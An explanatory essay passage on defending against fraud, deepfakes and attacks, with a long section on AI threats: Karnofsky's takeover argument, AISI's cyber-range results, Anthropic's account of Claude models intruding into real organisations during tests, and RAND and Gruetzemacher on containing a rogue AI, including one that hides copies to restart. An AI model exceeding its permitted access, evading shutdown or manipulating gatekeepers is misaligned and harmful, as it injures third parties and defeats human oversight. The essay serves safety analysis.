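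National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) reports that the FTC began enforcing the Act straight away by sending warning letters to several platforms. The Act also makes it a crime to publish such images knowingly, and TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) covers an early use of the government's powers. We can tell from the letters and seizures that the authorities are paying attention, but not how often platforms meet the deadline.

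It's also unclear how carefully a platform has to check a request. Mondaq's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* sets out two readings of the law. Under one, a request is valid as soon as it contains the required information, so victims get fast removal, but someone could use a false request to remove a lawful picture. Under the other, the platform has to verify the claim first, which makes false requests less of a problem but may make real victims wait longer.

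Even perfect compliance does not fully protect the victim. Thousands of people can save a picture in 48 hours, and a cropped version may not count as an identical copy. The victim also has to discover the image before asking anyone to remove it.

People in this position need to be careful about whom they bring in. In October 2026 the FTC (2026) persuaded a court to halt the activities of Digital Forensics, a company that sold help to sextortion victims. According to Money Talks News' *Young Men Were Sextorted*, the agency alleges that the company defrauded customers of more than $60 million over three years, charging between $1,499 and $20,000 for services it often didn't provide. The company is contesting the case. Free alternatives include StopNCII for adults and Take It Down, a service for children run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

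### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

Someone who can't stop an attack may still be safe if the attacker decides it isn't worthwhile. Strategists distinguish two ways to bring this about. *Deterrence by denial* makes the attack less likely to succeed or more expensive to attempt. *Deterrence by punishment* leaves the attack as easy as before but threatens the attacker with a loss afterwards. An attacker who cares only about profit will go ahead if:

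*chance of success × gain > cost of attacking + chance of punishment × loss from punishment*

Suppose an attack costs 1,000 to mount and brings in 10,000 if it succeeds.

| Situation | Chance of success | Chance of a punishment costing 50,000 | Attacker's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak defences and no threat | 50% | 0% | 4,000 |
| Strong defences | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| Weak defences and a credible threat | 50% | 10% | −1,000 |
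| Weak defences and an attacker out of reach | 50% | 0% | 4,000 |

In the third row, the victim is no better at stopping the attack than in the first row, but a rational attacker does not attack. Cold War threats of nuclear retaliation relied on the same effect.

To punish an attacker, somebody has to identify them, reach them and take away something they value. If the chances of these are 50%, 40% and 50%, the chance of punishment is 10%. If any one is zero, no threatened penalty will deter the attacker. This is why punishment does little against an anonymous fraudster in a country that won't extradite. It also fails against people with nothing to lose, and threats work poorly on a trafficked worker in a scam compound because someone else already controls what happens to them.

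The attacker also has to believe the threat of retaliation. Retaliating rarely gives victims back what they lost and may harm them further, so an attacker may expect them to let the matter drop. Letting a prosecutor decide whether to punish makes the threat more believable, as the salaried agent does in Schelling's account. A public prosecutor is also less likely than an angry victim to punish the wrong person, which matters when an attacker can frame someone else.

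The British rule works by denial, since checks and delays make it harder for a criminal to get the money. But criminals can move to an easier target. One person the evaluators interviewed compared fraud to a balloon that bulges somewhere else when squeezed. The threat of prison still applies when criminals change methods, provided the police can reach them. The Take It Down Act combines denial with the threat of punishment. Fast removal reduces the audience the publisher hoped for, and criminal penalties threaten the publisher directly.

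### When institutions fail

Help can arrive too late even when everyone agrees it's needed. The consumer group Which? made a formal complaint about APP fraud in September 2016, eight years before refunds became compulsory. Australia is putting duties on banks, phone companies and online platforms through a national scams framework. Australia's national auditor, the ANAO, found that 60 of the 163 planned steps were complete by March 2026. People defrauded before these protections take effect can't use them.

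A regulator can also come to serve the industry it oversees, which political scientists call *capture*. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* reports that the British refund limit was going to be £415,000, until the regulator reduced it to £85,000 after parts of the banking industry raised concerns. That alone doesn't prove capture, because regulators ought to listen to objections. In the first year, 108 refundable claims exceeded the lower limit, and victims lost about £4.9 million that the higher one would have returned, far less than the £30 million the regulator had predicted. The losses may grow as victims report large investment frauds.

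Some institutions are willing to help but can't keep up. One small payment firm told Frontier Economics that it blocks fraudsters, who then return through accounts at other firms. No firm can see the whole network, and firms still share little information in real time. A police force has the same difficulty when the suspects, the servers and the money are in three countries.

Help is least reliable when the institution depends on the attacker. Payment Expert cites an estimate that Meta's platforms show users 15 billion high-risk scam adverts a day and earn about $7 billion a year from them. Such a company may still remove many scams, but it loses revenue each time. Making it liable for victims' losses would give it a financial reason to prevent scams, as it did for the receiving banks.

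Getting help is harder when the attacker is the government. A journalist whose own country's intelligence service has put spyware on her phone can't expect much help from the police, and the courts may be no better. She needs someone outside that government's control, such as the phone's maker, a foreign court or a newspaper abroad. It's safer to make these contacts before an attack, while she can still do so privately.

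Ordinary fraud victims also need someone else to appeal to. A British customer whose bank refuses a refund can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, an independent body that can overrule the bank. At most firms, one or two of every hundred claims lead to such a complaint, but at four firms between 4 and 13 do.

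## Test the defence against an AI more capable than its defenders

A bank customer can appeal to the ombudsman because the ombudsman has power over the bank. If AI systems could overpower every court, army and government together, people would have nobody to appeal to. They might understand exactly what the systems were doing and still be unable to stop them.

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) gives a simple argument that AIs could defeat humanity, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, leaves aside the worry that AIs might subtly mislead people.

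His argument doesn't need an AI that is cleverer than people. Suppose a company builds one that can do whatever a person can do while working remotely at a computer. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained it could afterwards run a great many copies. If training takes 10³⁰ calculations and each copy needs 10¹⁴ a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year, the company could run:

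*10³⁰ ÷ (3 × 10²¹) ≈ 300 million copies for a year*

Karnofsky also arrives at several hundred million copies, using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could work out how to run more copies on each one.

Karnofsky argues that switching off the servers might not stop the AIs, because they could pay, trick or threaten some people into renting property and servers for them, or appear to be doing a company's work while using its machines for their own plans. He expects some warning signs, but compares the AIs to rebels in a civil war, who avoid hopeless attacks and wait until they see a chance to win together.

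The argument rests on two kinds of premise:

| Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| An AI can do the work of a skilled person at a computer | Capability |
| Its owners can run hundreds of millions of copies | Capability |
| The copies can obtain money, weapons and servers that people can't shut off | Capability |
| The AIs want to take power from people | Hostile aims |
| They are willing to cooperate with one another against people | Hostile aims |

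Karnofsky assumes the last two and leaves the reasons for later work. His argument is about who would win such a conflict, so we can't use it to estimate how likely one is. He thinks the capability is worrying enough by itself, because very few things could end civilisation even if they "tried".

The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing power the training takes. For an AI that took 10²⁶ calculations to train, the same arithmetic gives only about 32,000 copies, though its owner could buy more computers. The premise about safe servers is harder to judge. People mostly control the electricity, cooling and spare parts that data centres need, so a hidden population of AIs would have to stay fairly small until it had its own supplies.

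The argument also depends heavily on the AIs cooperating with each other. If half of them helped people instead, the attackers would lose much of their advantage in numbers. Karnofsky replies to people who expect a balance of power that it wouldn't help if the AIs sided with each other, and his argument assumes that they do.

### A hardened network with nobody defending it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published evidence about one of these capabilities on 1 December 2026. Its Zero Energy test simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and must obtain the data that would give it administrator control of the research department's computers, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI did not deliberately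 add a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

Two OpenAI models succeeded every time they finished a run:

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
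| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in a row leave little doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra usually wins under these conditions, but they don't prove that it always does. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still win twelve times in a row about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). At the median cost, an attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 60 attempts.

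The network ran automatic security software on its machines, but no person or AI was there to respond to an attack. The test therefore measured protection time, and the median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours. That is long enough only if defenders can detect and respond to an attack sooner. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Schwartau's example company, which needs 9 minutes and 10 seconds to respond, could have interrupted even that run if it had detected the model. A company that reads its alerts only in office hours could leave one unread for 64 hours over a weekend, which is longer than either model's median.

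Adding defenders to the test might also change the protection time. A model that had to stay hidden would probably work more slowly, giving the defenders more time, but it would also be harder to detect. Since one effect helps the defenders and the other hurts them, nobody can work out from the present results how often a competent security team would win.

Several conditions made the attack easier. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords was also off. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will test models starting from both outside and inside the network.

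Real companies can also be easier targets than Zero Energy, because they have employees whom an attacker can deceive and old systems they haven't replaced. Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also warns that the test doesn't show they could get past a capable security team. AISI had pointed out this gap after testing an earlier model. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that AISI wanted future simulations to include defences that respond during the attack.

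### Claude's intrusions into real systems

AI models have already broken into real organisations by accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which a Claude model had to find secret information on a fictional company's network. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the exercises, and some attacked real systems.

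Anthropic did not notice at the time. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 23 July Anthropic responded by starting a search of the records of 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In August it found a fourth, from January, in records that the first search had missed.

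The delay was therefore up to nearly four months for the first three incidents and between six and eight months for the fourth. Each run had lasted only 10 to 34 hours. On 27 July, Anthropic tried to inform the three organisations it knew about at the time. It reached two of them, and neither had detected anything.

| Model | What it got into | What ended the attack | What is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
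| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Another organisation's machine, with administrator access | The model used up the amount of text it was allowed to process | It read one person's personal information |
| Opus 4.7 | A company's live database | The company's system stopped responding | It copied email addresses and chat histories |
| Mythos 5 | A security firm's database | The session timed out | It saw data in the database |
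| Internal research model | A company's web application and cloud accounts | The model recognised that the company was real | It downloaded files |

Mythos 5 reached the security firm by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of software. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package in about an hour, the only quick detection in the four cases. By then, 15 systems had installed it. One of them exposed login details that the model used to enter the firm's database, and removing the package could not undo that intrusion.

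Much of the other damage was reversible. The organisations could change stolen passwords, restore altered settings and delete a remote-control program that the research model had left behind. Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account, which the company could restore if it had a backup.

The victims did have an unusual advantage, because Anthropic kept a step-by-step record of what each model had done and could tell them which passwords and machines to check. A company that finds a spy after its own records have expired has to guess where to look. But the victims got this help only because the organisation responsible for the attack looked for evidence of it and came forward.

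These incidents are weak evidence that AI models have hostile aims. In a later assessment, Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise, coordinated with other AIs or tried to hide their actions. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software stopped the command from working.

The assessment is still troubling. In July Anthropic had mostly blamed the test setup. It later concluded that the models had also been reckless, and that Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed that this was part of the exercise, and went ahead. An AI can evidently harm people without wanting to, and its victims need the same defences whether the attack is reckless or deliberate.

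Anthropic is reporting on its own products, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. The problem also extends beyond one company's misconfigured tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI reported separate unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 after deliberately giving it internet access.

### Three last resorts against a rogue AI

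In each of Anthropic's cases, a single copy of a model was working on an exercise that eventually ended. A rogue AI that had spread around the world would be much harder to stop. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* points out that models already run in several data centres at once, and that a rogue one could copy itself to any server it could reach.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three extreme measures that a country could in principle take quickly and without waiting for others to agree.

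**An electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere sends out a pulse that can damage power grids and electronics far below. In 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. A country using this against an AI would need enough warheads to cover the places where the AI was running. The pulse can reach only the part of the Earth's surface in direct line of sight, which is:

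*share of the surface = h ÷ 2(R + h)*

Here *h* is the height of the explosion and *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. At 400 kilometres the share is about 3%, so covering the whole planet would take at least 34 explosions, even if the areas they covered fitted together perfectly. The effect also varies with distance, and shielded equipment might survive. Hospitals and water pumps would lose power, and another nuclear state might mistake the launches for an attack on itself.

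One possible defence is to shut down the internet worldwide. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, which use shared protocols to tell each other where to send data. Interfering with these protocols could cut the networks off from one another. Egypt's government did something similar within one country in January 2011, when it ordered internet providers to disconnect and most of the country went offline for about five days. A worldwide shutdown may be practically impossible because there are so many cables and alternative routes, according to 112.ua's account of Vermeer's paper. Copies of the AI could also keep running on disconnected machines, while the people trying to coordinate a response would have no internet access.

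**Specialised AI.** Vermeer considers "digital vermin" that would spread through computers and use up the resources a rogue AI needs, and a hunter-killer that would find the rogue AI and delete it. Somebody would have to build and test these programs beforehand, then release them on other people's machines. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, notes that Vermeer is unsure whether the vermin could compete with a rogue AI. A hunter-killer would probably need to be as unconstrained as the AI it was hunting, so its makers might end up with two AIs they couldn't control.

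According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), Vermeer thinks none of the three measures is reliable because of great uncertainty about whether they would work, catastrophic side effects and severe practical obstacles. His analysis is preliminary, and an unreliable measure can still be useful. For example, disconnecting a few networks might slow an AI down long enough for people to do something else. Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise doubted that the government could even shut down the affected machines on a large scale.

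### When control is costly or impossible to regain

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, builds his framework on the difference between the two. People need a response plan if control is extremely costly to regain, but no plan will help if regaining it is impossible, which leaves them with awareness without recourse. Useful work then has to happen earlier, to change the world so that regaining control would be costly instead of impossible.

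In his response plan, people first contain the AI by cutting off what it depends on, such as data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. They then remove the threat before turning anything back on.

The right kind of containment depends on whether the AI is resisting. For example, many AI agents might interact so fast that they exhaust a power supply before anyone can intervene, even though none is trying to escape human control. An automatic circuit breaker could separate them, and the operators could reset it once they had fixed the fault. But a resisting AI may wait for the reset. Gruetzemacher therefore wants officials to escalate in steps against such an AI, and to keep each step in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

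Verification could be very difficult. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits itself into pieces and hides them on people's phones and other devices. A small program monitors the news and restarts the AI when it detects reports that officials are relaxing the restrictions. The surest remedy would be to leave the devices disconnected or replace them all, but he doubts that people would accept this unless the damage had already been enormous.

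He sorts containment into three levels of severity. The lowest affects at most one data centre, and the middle shuts down groups of data centres or parts of the network. The highest shuts down power and production, which would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. An early response could avoid the highest level, because an AI that has just escaped still depends on a few computers that people can identify. This is no longer possible once it has copies elsewhere. The protection time here is the time the AI needs to spread, and detection and reaction must together take less time than that.

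Gruetzemacher recommends two kinds of preparation. One closes off ways for an AI to gain power, for instance by building robots that act only with cryptographic authorisation from a person, or by giving people a physical switch that quickly shuts down a power plant. The other makes emergency shutdowns less harmful, through food reserves, medicine supplies and spare power equipment. Officials who know that people can survive a shutdown will be more willing to order one.

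Some invented numbers illustrate this second benefit. Suppose a takeover would kill 8 billion people, a power shutdown would kill 400 million, and the shutdown would prevent the takeover half the time. If officials want to minimise expected deaths, they should order it when the chance of a takeover is above:

*400 million ÷ (0.5 × 8 billion) = 10%*

If preparation reduced the deaths from a shutdown to 40 million, the threshold would fall to 1%. But at a 1% chance, 99 of every 100 shutdowns would be unnecessary, and those 99 would kill about 4 billion people. Preparation lets officials act on weaker evidence, but they still have good reason to get better evidence first.

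Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework's scope, yet says that the most severe shutdowns require extremely confident verification, which may not come quickly. People may also be unable to tell during a crisis whether regaining control would be costly or impossible. If they wrongly conclude that it's impossible, they may give up on a response that would have worked.

He calls this kind of preparation politically tractable, and it probably is compared with halting AI development, but it's still slow. After the hijacking of ET-702, Switzerland took nearly seven years to put two fighter jets on standby around the clock, even though everyone involved knew how to do it. Redesigning power grids in many countries would take much longer.

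### Limits that bind a superintelligence

Preparation is more promising if some things are impossible even for a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any person. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize that engineers can build safeguards on the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They think such safeguards might block some of an AI's attacks, delay others and expose the AI while it tries, though they don't expect a perfect defence.

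In their example, Alice wants to send Bob a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob move their encryption keys offline, shield their equipment against signal leaks, and switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Eventually they use a *one-time pad*, a random key as long as the message, which they share beforehand and use only once.

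No amount of intelligence can break a one-time pad. Suppose the message is a single digit, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the key is a coin toss. Alice changes the digit before sending it if the coin lands heads, and leaves it alone if it lands tails. AIvan sees a 1 half the time whether she means yes or no, so it learns nothing about her answer from the digit. The same holds for a message of any length, because every possible message is equally compatible with what AIvan sees.

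The pad protects the message only in transit. AIvan could still read it on Bob's screen, steal the key or persuade Alice to reveal it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion is uncertain and risks exposing the AI, especially when several people must agree to bypass a safeguard. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of persuading any one person, and five people must agree to open a vault. If their decisions are independent, the AI succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts (0.2⁵). If it approaches all five, and each person who refuses has a 50% chance of reporting it, there is a 92% chance that at least one does.

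If one trick works on everybody, such as a forged order from a boss they all trust, the AI's chance could rise back to nearly 20%. Even if the decisions are independent, an AI that could try 1,000 such vaults would have about a 27% chance of opening at least one, unless the reports led somebody to stop it.

There is also much evidence that people can defeat safeguards of this type. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran although their control network had no internet connection. It probably got in on a USB stick. A shielded room stops working when somebody opens the door. Restricting how much data can leave a building does little to protect a 256-bit encryption key, which would leak in about four minutes at one bit per second. If human attackers can get past these measures, a superintelligence should find it easier.

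The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tested the human weakness by role-play. He played an AI confined to a computer and tried to persuade a volunteer gatekeeper to release it, using only text. He won some games and lost others. He played only a few and kept the conversations secret, so the games are weak evidence about how often persuasion would work, but they suggest that a single gatekeeper isn't enough.

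A bigger problem is that the safeguards would have to cover armies, laboratories, power stations, water supplies and cars, all of which could become weapons. An AI that killed 1% of the world's population might frighten the rest into submission, and people who correctly judged that it could kill that many again would have good reason to obey. The safeguards would also need repeated testing and improvement, which could take years, while AI might become much more capable within months.

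The hypothesis is most convincing for a few things that people rarely need to use, such as the materials for a nuclear weapon, because their guards can put up with slow procedures and several signatures. It's least convincing for a whole economy, because millions of people need quick access to machines that can do harm. Even so, a safeguard at the target protects against criminals and hostile states as well as a rogue AI, so it's worth having even for someone who thinks Karnofsky's premises about hostile aims are unlikely.

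### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use powerful AI too. In 2026 British officials spent a month using it to look for flaws in the code of nine government organisations, according to Intertek (2026). AISI's engineers spent two weeks searching a test version of their own research platform, and AISI reports that they found and fixed several real problems. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* quotes an NCSC official as saying the government was finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find.

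This is good evidence that AI helps with prevention. Fixing a flaw before anyone exploits it can lengthen protection time or stop the attack. None of these projects measured how quickly AI detects or cuts off an attacker.

Anthropic's search of its records comes closer to measuring detection. It used AI agents to review 141,006 runs and identified three incidents in about a day. One person spending ten minutes on each run would have needed about 12 years. In a wider search, Anthropic filtered roughly 481 million records down to 9.2 million, had Claude review those, and found no further incidents of similar severity.

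AI made that search much faster, but only after someone decided to run it. Most of the delay came before 23 July, while nobody was looking. The first search also missed the records containing the January incident. To cut detection time from months to minutes, a defender would have to run the AI continuously on the right records and have somebody ready to act on what it found.

There is less evidence about reaction time. AISI could provide some by adding an AI defender to Zero Energy and recording how often it removes the attacker before the network falls. It would also need to count how often the defender disconnects machines unnecessarily, because a defender that stopped every attack by shutting everything down would be useless to a company.

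To trust an AI defender, however fast it is, users need a way to filter out false alarms and skilled people to check its findings, as NCSC New Zealand advises. They also need enough staff to make the repairs. If AI finds 400 flaws in a company's software and its engineers can fix ten a week, the repairs will take 40 weeks. Help Net Security quotes the NCSC's Haigh as saying that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, are only four to six months behind the leading ones. Attackers could therefore have an equally good tool for finding the flaws when the engineers have fixed little more than half of them.

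The defender's AI also has to stay on the defender's side. AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A company that gave such a model administrator rights across its network would be taking a serious risk to reduce another. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs that people turn to for help may even be cooperating with the attackers.

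An attacker could also rehearse against a copy of the defender's model until it found something the model overlooks. Defending with models from different developers would help, provided they don't all overlook the same things.

A company can limit the damage from a mistaken or disloyal AI by restricting what it may do alone. For example, it could let the AI isolate up to ten machines for 15 minutes while a person decides what to do next, but not let it delete backups or create administrator accounts. This would be enough to contain an intruder who has taken over one laptop. If the intruder reached 500 machines within a minute, the limit would leave at least 490 connected, and the company would need a separate way to shut down the whole network.
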